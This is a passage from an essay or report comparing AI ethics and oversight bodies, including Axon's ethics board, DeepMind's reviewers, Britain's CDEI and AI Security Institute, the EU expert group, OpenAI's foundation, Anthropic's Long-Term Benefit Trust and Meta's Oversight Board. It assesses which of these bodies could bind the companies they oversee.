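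In their second report, in 2018, the reviewers pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet. That November DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new health division at Google. It also disbanded the panel, saying that a body designed for a British project did not suit a global one. Critics said the transfer broke DeepMind's assurances that it would keep patients' data separate from Google. DeepMind answered that the hospitals still controlled the data.

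DeepMind's reason for closing the panel was plausible, because reviewers of a few British hospital contracts were not an obvious choice to oversee a worldwide business. Yet DeepMind could have replaced them before the product moved to Google. The reviewers, who had been free to warn the public about Google's influence, lost their role when Google took over the product.

### How Axon's board worked

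Axon, which was called Taser until 2017, sells stun guns, body cameras and software for storing police video. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 it supplied cameras and software to 47 of the 69 largest American police agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*.

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's membership and funding in unusual detail. The eleven members included technologists, lawyers and people with experience in law enforcement. Axon chose the first members, then added others whom those members had suggested and approved. It paid each member $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some members declined the money or gave it away. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the agenda and received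 $20,000 towards its costs. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

Axon promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain the data and reasoning behind its algorithms. Members said they had always received the information they asked for. In return, they signed limited confidentiality agreements, which let them discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but not while it was in development or if the company dropped it. Members therefore needed Axon's permission to describe their clearest successes, the products it abandoned on their advice.

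Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join the board, but most declined, some because of the confidentiality agreements. In April 2018, more than 40 of these groups wrote to the board, warning that its work would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. The board conceded that it was not diverse enough and said it regretted the refusals. The groups had a good point about whose acceptance mattered, but by staying away they left the board with fewer members likely to raise that point.

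### Face recognition on body cameras

The board judged each proposed use of a technology by describing it, estimating its benefits, estimating its drawbacks, and then asking whether a different design would improve the balance. One proposal was to let officers confirm the identity of drivers who had no licence with them. This might spare some drivers a trip to the police station, but the board did not know how often such trips happened. It considered requiring the driver's consent but doubted that this would be enough, because people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

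In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The software made more mistakes with women than with men, and with people of colour than with white people, and a false match could lead police to stop an innocent person. The board also said that no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products and to reply publicly.

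Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, accepted the advice on body cameras. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes his statement that Axon would not sell face-matching products for the cameras "at this time".

It is unclear how much this commitment changed. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not have supported continuous scanning for a full shift. Like the 14-day rule in 1984, the commitment prohibited something that was not yet practical, but no law would require Axon to keep it once the technology improved.

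The board's reasoning made the commitment easier to drop. Its main conclusion rested on error rates, which engineers were likely to reduce, and Warnock's secretariat had warned against limits of that kind. The board left the harder moral question of whether accurate face recognition would be acceptable to a later board, which was a sensible way to reach agreement among eleven people with different views.

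Most of the members had left by the time that question became urgent. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first in the world to test Axon's face recognition cameras, with up to 50 officers, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). In an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert review. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), the researcher Kate Robertson said the trial was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

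### The Taser drone

Axon later asked the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. The company proposed a small pilot in which officers would use the drone only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The members took seriously the possibility that this would save lives, and worked out conditions for a trial, including that the weapon must never fire autonomously and that police must first get legislators' permission.

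In May 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a police pilot of Taser-equipped drones, even with safeguards. The Policing Project later published the majority's reasons. The majority said that some officers already misused Tasers, including on children and people under restraint, and that some police agencies did not enforce their own rules. They also cited a literature review that had found mixed evidence on whether Tasers led police to use force more often. Finally, they expected police to use the drones disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups.

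On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It wanted to install them in schools and other public places, with cameras that streamed live video. Smith compared them to fire sprinklers and argued that they could disable an attacker within seconds. Fortune (2022) quotes his claim that the only current answer to a mass shooter was "another person with a gun".

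The board had never assessed this use. When members learned of the coming announcement, they begged Axon to hold back. Nine of the twelve resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says that Axon broke its commitment to consult them and ignored years of warnings about constant surveillance. They saw "no realistic chance" that the drones would solve the problem of mass shootings. They acknowledged that their role was only advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but they had lost faith in the company.

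Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned. Smith called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before he could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman replied that what Smith called a public dialogue was "really just jumping over the head of the board". Smith was entitled to disagree with the board and argue his case publicly, but Axon had promised to consult it before launching such a product, and announcing the drone first made that promise mean very little.

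The resignations and public criticism appear to have stopped Axon's plan for Taser-armed drones, at least for a time, after the board's vote had failed to do so. However, board members can resign only once, and afterwards they no longer see what the company is planning. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

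### Access, publicity and power

| Body | What it could see | What it could say publicly | What it could stop | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | A draft face recognition policy, had it met | General lessons; Google planned a report | Nothing | Google |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Not disclosed | It published nothing | Reportedly, uses of a future general AI | Not disclosed |
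| DeepMind's health reviewers | The health division's work | Annual reports, including criticism | Nothing | DeepMind |
| Axon's board | Products in development and the data behind them | Reports, and comments on public products | Nothing | Axon, or members by resigning |

Axon's board probably achieved more than the others because it saw products early. Its members stressed that design changes are cheap at the start but may be too expensive later. They also had a public platform, so Axon risked embarrassment if it ignored them. DeepMind's health reviewers had a similar platform, but they were examining an agreement the hospital had already made.

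### Ethics washing

Ben Wagner, a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, calls superficial efforts of this kind "ethics washing", which he defines in O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* as pretending to do ethical things to reach some other end, "like avoiding regulation". Liz O'Sullivan, who had left an AI company over its work on Project Maven, similarly thought that large companies appointing overseers without authority seemed to be "doing it for the press".

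Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives. A more practical test is whether the company gave up something it wanted because of the board's advice.

Google's council never gave any advice, so this test is inconclusive in its case. There are some signs of a political purpose. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have invited James and Gibbens to appease critics on the right, and noted that Google's chief executive met President Trump at about the same time. James herself asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". Bryson, however, found that the Google staff she spoke to were deeply worried about face recognition and had planned to give the council a real policy to criticise. She also thought the company was concerned about liability and wanted to show that it had tried its best. Google may have wanted both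 good advice and good publicity, but it closed the council too soon to tell which mattered more.

The charge that AI ethics boards are for show fits DeepMind's board poorly, because the founders demanded it from Google and a secret board does little for publicity. Still, the public knew the board existed, which provided some reassurance without the companies having to show that it did anything. DeepMind's panel of health reviewers published criticism of the company that appointed them, which a panel purely for show would not have done. But patients who took comfort from the panel had no say when DeepMind closed it.

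Axon passes the test for most of the board's existence. It withdrew a new tool for collecting social media data after the board intervened, and it supported legislation to control licence plate readers at the members' urging. A company using its board to avoid regulation would probably not have supported that legislation. O'Sullivan's suspicion is therefore too broad, though it fits the drone announcement better, since Axon kept an ethics board but bypassed it on a weapon the chief executive badly wanted to build.

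Even advice that a company sincerely accepts can later become good publicity. When Smith (2025) announced in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had resumed its evaluation of the technology, he described the 2019 decision as a pause and praised the company for having been the first in its industry to say "not yet".

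## AI ethics bodies created by governments

Google and Axon could abandon their advisers because the advisers were protected only by the companies' own promises. An ethics body with a public mandate ought to be more secure. In 2018 Britain and the European Commission each set up such a body for AI. British ministers intended theirs to be permanent, but by January 2025 the government had divided the body's staff among other teams. The Commission's expert group lasted only two years, but some of its work ended up in law.

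### The Lords committee of 2018

The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017 under Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. It resembled Warnock's inquiry in form. Its thirteen members included a bishop, a sociologist and a film producer, and they considered about 225 written submissions over nine months. The committee ceased to exist when it published its report in April 2018, according to its web page.

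One witness, Baroness Harding, recommended the Warnock committee as an example, praising it for holding the moral debate while the technology was still developing. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, quotes her view that it had "settled public opinion", although Parliament argued about embryos for six years after the Warnock report. She raised the subject again in 2026. Matt Hancock, the minister responsible for digital policy, cited the HFEA as a model for the government's planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. He wanted technical experts to work alongside "ethicists who understand what should be done".

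The committee was more cautious than either of them. It thought a general AI law would be inappropriate at that stage and preferred to rely on existing regulators. It noted that a statutory Centre modelled on the HFEA would look much like a regulator, and warned ministers not to create a regulator by accident.

In January 2026, during the debate on superintelligence, Clement-Jones told the Lords that his committee had "certainly" recommended the Warnock approach and that it had "sadly" not been followed (Hansard). This contradicts what he said when he presented the committee's report to the House in 2018: "We did not suggest any new regulatory body for AI" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*). His later claim is true only in the loose sense that the committee wanted the country to agree on ethical principles before considering legislation. Warnock had also proposed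 a licensing authority and criminal penalties, which were the parts that bound researchers.

The committee proposed a voluntary code based on five principles. The Centre might check that companies followed the code and withdraw its seal of approval from those that did not. The fifth principle, that AI should never be given "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings", came closest to a moral limit. But it is not a bright-line rule, because an inspector could not tell from the wording whether it forbids a program that deceives people by bluffing at poker.

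The committee also thought that talk of superintelligent machines distracted from more mundane risks, which was reasonable given what AI could do in 2018. As a result, however, its members never asked whether anyone should be allowed to build such a machine. Warnock's committee, by contrast, had set a limit on embryo culture before any laboratory could reach it.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

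The UK government announced the Centre in late 2017. In a consultation the following June, it called a statutory footing "critical" to the Centre's long-term independence and authority. Margot James, a digital minister, told MPs in a parliamentary debate that the Centre would become "totally independent of the Government in due course". She believed only an independent Centre could become the world's leading authority on data ethics.

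The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), published that November, set out a much weaker interim arrangement. The Centre would begin as an advisory committee of the culture department, staffed by the department's civil servants, and its chair would have to agree each year's work with the minister. The government promised to answer substantive recommendations within six months, about as long as American law had once given the health secretary, but no statute bound it to that deadline.

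The Centre had to promote innovation as well as ethics, and its terms of reference required it to consider how its advice might affect Britain's attractiveness to investors. Some charities and academics doubted that it could challenge unethical practices while staying close to industry, and some businesses complained that the plan focused too much on ethics. Ministers replied that the two aims supported each other. They often do, because people are more willing to use technology they trust. But an ethics body is most needed when the aims conflict, and the Centre answered to a department that wanted the digital economy to grow.

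The Centre's board was at least as broad as most bioethics commissions, so its membership was not the problem. Roger Taylor chaired it, and its members included Robert Winston, a pioneer of embryo testing; the Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on the Lords committee; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher whom Google later chose for its own council. Taylor did have an awkward second job as chair of Ofqual, England's exam regulator. In August 2020 the government abandoned Ofqual's algorithm for setting school grades after protests, so the Centre's chair was involved in the country's biggest controversy over an algorithm.

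The Centre's first two reviews covered online targeting, meaning the use of personal data to decide what people see, and bias in algorithms. The second, published in November 2020, recommended a legal duty on public bodies to disclose algorithms that significantly influenced important decisions about individuals. The government did not legislate, but it worked with the Centre on a voluntary standard form for such disclosures. In 2024 it made the form compulsory for central government as a matter of policy. This was probably the Centre's clearest effect on anyone's conduct, though it applied to officials rather than to the companies developing AI.

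### How the Centre disappeared

The promised statute was never enacted. In September 2023, two months before the government hosted the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the news site The Record reported that ministers had quietly disbanded the Centre's advisory board. In February 2024 the government removed the word "ethics" from the Centre's name. The UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* explained that the new name described the mission more accurately, since the staff now developed tools to help organisations adopt AI.

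The unit kept that name for less than a year. In January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that the unit's staff were joining three other teams. Those working on the public sector's use of AI went to the Government Digital Service, and those working on AI assurance (checking and certifying that systems work as they should) went to a unit for promoting AI's economic opportunities. The researchers who surveyed public attitudes went to a team on digital inclusion. In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up the technology department and moved the Government Digital Service to the culture department, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

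In the UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), technology minister Ian Murray said that renaming the Centre had not changed its remit, although its functions had evolved. The unit argued that specialists would be more useful if they worked beside the people introducing AI. That may be true for tools and technical guidance, but it is a poor arrangement for moral advice, because an official inside a delivery team is badly placed to tell ministers publicly not to do something.

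Ministers could do all this without Parliament's approval, so the Centre was hardly more secure than Axon's board, despite its public mandate. The HFEA, which was established by an Act of Parliament, had survived two attempts to abolish it.

### The European expert group

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Close to half of its 52 members came from companies and business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch. Most of the others were academics, many of them computer scientists or lawyers, and a smaller number came from consumer, digital-rights and labour organisations. Floridi was a member of this group too.

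The American National Commission kept researchers in a minority, and by that standard this body had too many members from the field it was judging. The European Commission had a reason to invite companies, because it wanted guidelines they would use. But inviting them also gave them a say in whether to call some of their own possible products unacceptable.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of only four ethicists in the group by his own count. In April 2019, as the group published its guidelines, he described its work in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as a case of "ethics washing". The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", things that Europeans should never do with AI. After months of discussion their candidates included:

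- autonomous weapons that kill people
- scoring of citizens by the state
- AI systems that people can no longer understand and control

According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä gently asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision of AI then insisted on removing "red lines". The published guidelines describe several of the same subjects as "critical concerns". Metzinger concluded that companies cultivated ethical debate to delay regulation, though he still thought the guidelines were the best any government had at the time.

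This is one participant's account, but the published wording is consistent with it. The change mattered because people can still weigh the harms and benefits of a use of AI that is labelled a "concern" rather than a red line. In the group's defence, the guidelines were voluntary and could not have prohibited anything. A prohibition belonged in the group's advice on legislation, and its policy recommendations of June 2019 did call for a ban on using AI to score people on a mass scale.

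In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) argue more generally against red lines. They think AI ethics works best when it stays close to the engineers and avoids strong claims about right and wrong, because people react against limits that outsiders impose. They concede that such ethics has to be narrow and pragmatic. Their advice may suit a company's internal reviewers, but the history of embryo research counts against it as a rule for governments. British scientists accepted a strict limit and even campaigned for the law that contained it, because the alternative was a ban.

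### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

More than 350 organisations tried out a checklist based on the group's guidelines. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised legislation on AI, so officials soon needed content for a law. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it said it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines. Such systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. The Act made human oversight, good data, transparency and robustness legal duties for developers of high-risk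 systems.

The Act also bans some practices outright. As legislators adopted it in 2024, it prohibited:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality or characteristics
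- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places by live face recognition or similar methods for policing, with exceptions for serious cases such as searches for missing people

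The bans took effect in February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Only one of Metzinger's three examples, social scoring, clearly became a prohibition. The Commission first proposed banning it only for public authorities, and legislators extended the ban to companies. The Act excludes military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. It also does not ban AI that people cannot understand or control, although developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. Several of the other bans came from the European Parliament, which was under pressure from digital-rights groups.

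It is hard to say how much of the Act depended on the expert group. Daly and colleagues note that the Parliament had asked the Commission as early as February 2017 to update the law on robotics in line with ethical principles. Some kind of law was therefore likely without the group, which mainly contributed requirements that officials could turn into legal duties. The British Centre still achieved less, despite having a permanent office and lasting longer. Its recommendation on algorithms was at least as specific as most of the European guidelines, but British ministers were not preparing a law that could include it. Being temporary also mattered less for the Commission's experts, because they finished their advice before the drafting began and did not need to stay in office to influence it.

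The European expert group succeeded by compromising, much as Warnock had. She settled for recommendations that Parliament might pass, and the group settled for wording that companies would sign. But the group also gave industry nearly half its seats and removed barriers from its text. The Warnock committee kept its barriers and never gave fertility clinics that large a share of seats.

### The AI Security Institute

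Britain's main public body for frontier AI, the AI Security Institute, does a different job. It describes its task as understanding what advanced AI can do, testing ways to reduce the risks, and helping to shape policy. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It moved to the Cabinet Office in the July 2026 reorganisation.

Its technical judgment is valuable. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-wrote the government's 2017 review of AI, called it the best institute of its kind in the world. But she added that companies "can release anything to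 the general public".

The institute has no mandate to decide what AI companies should be allowed to release. Its large experiments on persuasion, for example, examined what makes a chatbot better at changing people's minds. They could not settle how persuasive a company should be allowed to make its product, or whether it should be allowed to use that ability to influence voters. The institute's work is like that of the HFEA's inspectors, but there is no licence committee to receive its findings and no Act for such a committee to apply.

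Even a technical body makes some moral choices, because someone has to decide which dangers to test for. Michael Birtwistle, who had led the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's work on regulation, told MPs and peers that the institute's scope had narrowed from safety to security and that its stated agenda no longer mentioned algorithmic bias (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). The government may have had good reasons to concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, but when it made that choice there was no body like the Centre to ask publicly whether unfair treatment by AI mattered less.

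Unlike the Centre's successors, the institute also depends on the companies for access, because it has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model. An AI company that refuses the institute access can still sell its model in Britain, whereas a British clinic that refused to admit the HFEA's inspectors would risk its licence.

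*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in British law, but it put the need to define harms and acceptable risks first. A legal power to demand access to models would give the institute better evidence, but it would not settle which risks the public should accept.

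## AI company bodies with legal powers

Google and Axon could reject their ethics boards' advice, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each given a body outside management more than an advisory role. OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and dismiss company directors, and Meta has agreed to follow its Oversight Board's decisions on whether particular posts stay online. No legislature required these arrangements, though two state attorneys general influenced OpenAI's.

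### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It later created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nobody had the legal authority to overrule the OpenAI directors who removed Altman. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after four days, and most of those directors left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

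The board could dismiss the chief executive but could not make the staff work for a replacement. Many employees also owned stakes in the company that would have lost much of their value if it had collapsed. The directors made their position worse by explaining so little, because employees who might have sympathised with them had no specific charge to judge.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is weaker evidence about safety decisions than people often assume. An independent review commissioned by the company's new board found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. A board that blocked one dangerous product and published its reasons might get more support than one that removed a popular leader without explaining why.

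### OpenAI's nonprofit since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director.

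OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, because they supervise charities in the states where it operates and is incorporated. Its memorandum with California confirms the foundation's control over the directors and lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee demand changes to safety measures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions.

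A group of OpenAI's staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. After approval at that stage, the release goes ahead unless the committee steps in, whereas an embryo researcher may not start work without the HFEA's approval.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. It also gives two elected officials grounds to complain if OpenAI breaks its commitments. But Aprill pointed out that many people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, and for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

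OpenAI has partly dealt with this problem. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, although he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano was earlier one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release against management's wishes. This may be because managers fix or withdraw weak models before the committee has to act, or because the committee is too deferential. Outsiders can't tell which because companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed, as Aprill noted. The foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but no one outside it chooses its directors. The attorneys general are the only participants in the arrangement who answer to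 voters.

### Anthropic's trust and its shareholders

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of shares that carries the power to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can therefore weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders.

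The company began selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file first, sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, currently four of seven |
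| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

The Trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the others. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one "designated" director and let employees decide by a vote. It can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

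Without that seat, the Trust would have chosen only three of the seven directors. This is probably why the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Consulting employees makes some sense after what happened at OpenAI, since directors whom the staff reject may not last. But employees who own shares have a financial stake in the company, which the trustees are not supposed to have.

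The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Jay Kreps, who held one of the board seats the Trust fills, resigned in May 2026. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust could choose a majority of the board, but with the seat empty its appointees could not outvote the others.

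### Who the trustees are

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 there were four of them, with one place vacant, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve
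- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

None of Anthropic's four trustees works in AI development, so all are lay members. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it presented the trustees' range of expertise and lack of shares in the company as strengths. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Warnock's committee could rely on its embryologist, but the Trust has no equivalent now that Christiano has left.

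The trustees' independence is open to question too. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders had helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or compromise the Trust. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had helped Harvard obtain access to Claude in an advisory post he gave up weeks before joining the Trust. Neither move shows that anyone acted improperly, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason not to antagonise it. The HFEA's rules keep its chair further from the field it regulates.

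The trustees don't represent any outside group. Patients, workers and users can't vote them out, and the successors that trustees choose are likely to resemble them.

### What the Trust can see and stop

The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. It can do so only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees advise executives and choose the directors who supervise them. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, hold Trust seats. But Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

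Anthropic has to warn the Trust before certain major steps. In the company's charter before the share sale, these included handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. loops infers that the notice is meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors. Outsiders can't easily judge what else the trustees learn, because as of October Anthropic had published neither the agreement that governs the Trust nor a related voting agreement. loops wanted both published, which seems a modest request of a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

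Shareholders may be able to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. When Anthropic created the Trust, it said a large enough supermajority could do so. The company described this as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, but investors could also use it against trustees who cost them money. Public investors can't win a general vote without the founders, who hold 50.1%. That protects the Trust from outside pressure as long as the founders support it. If the founders can't agree among themselves, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

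The founders' special share will disappear once enough of them have left. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that no one can replace all the directors at once. The Trust will probably then become more powerful.

### Permission to put the public first

Supporters of Anthropic's structure say it lets directors turn down profit for the sake of safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Elon Musk offered so much money for the company that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is designed to keep such a refusal from being a breach.

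A Delaware court supported this view in July 2026. It held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not get the highest price when they sell it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). The law protects the directors' decision about how to balance competing interests if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

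The same rule protects directors who favour profit, as long as they considered the public. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so people harmed by a model could not use this law to challenge its release. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would be when the public benefit became costly.

Anthropic's Trust has not visibly faced that test. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or forced the company to do something its executives opposed. Critics quoted by Kahn have the opposite worry, that the Trust and the founders leave public shareholders too little say. Both complaints can be right, because a company can reduce its investors' power without giving the public any.

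### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an outside Oversight Board that regularly overrules it. The board began taking cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or leaves it up, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It may reject the board's advice on general policy but has voluntarily committed to respond publicly within 60 days.

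Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It can't take the money back or dismiss members because of their rulings. But the trust will eventually run out unless Meta adds to it, so the board is better protected against punishment for a single decision than against Meta gradually losing interest.

The board issued its first five rulings in January 2021 and overturned four of Facebook's decisions. That May it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account after the attack on the US Capitol but objected that Facebook had no rule allowing an indefinite suspension. It told the company to choose a penalty that its rules provided for, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension with a review at the end.

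The board's recommendations do not bind Meta, as a case from Cambodia shows. Hun Sen, then prime minister, had threatened opponents with violence in a video that Meta left online because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but refused to suspend the accounts.

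Supporters of Meta's Oversight Board point out that the company often follows its advice. By the board's count in December 2025, Meta had implemented about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. One led Meta to tell users which rule they had broken. Critics reply that the board decides only a few dozen cases a year out of millions of appeals, and that it has no control over the software that determines which posts people see. A company can also accept many small recommendations and still make its largest decisions alone. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. That April, the board said Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not shown that it had first examined their effects on human rights.

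The Oversight Board's members come from many countries and include former judges, journalists and a former prime minister of Denmark. Facebook chose the first four, who then helped it choose the others, so they don't formally represent users. But users can bring cases and anyone can submit comments on them. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee gives outsiders such a way to be heard.

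In January 2026 the board took up its first case about a permanent account ban. It has also ruled on AI-generated sexual images of real women. However, its authority covers what people post on Meta's platforms, and it has no say in whether Meta releases a new AI model.

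## Which features made moral deliberation binding

Meta must follow its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, as British embryologists must follow the HFEA's on every experiment. Most of the other bodies could only advise, though some of them still changed what researchers could lawfully do. In the table, "mixed" means lay members sat alongside specialists, and a dash means the column does not apply or has no clear answer.

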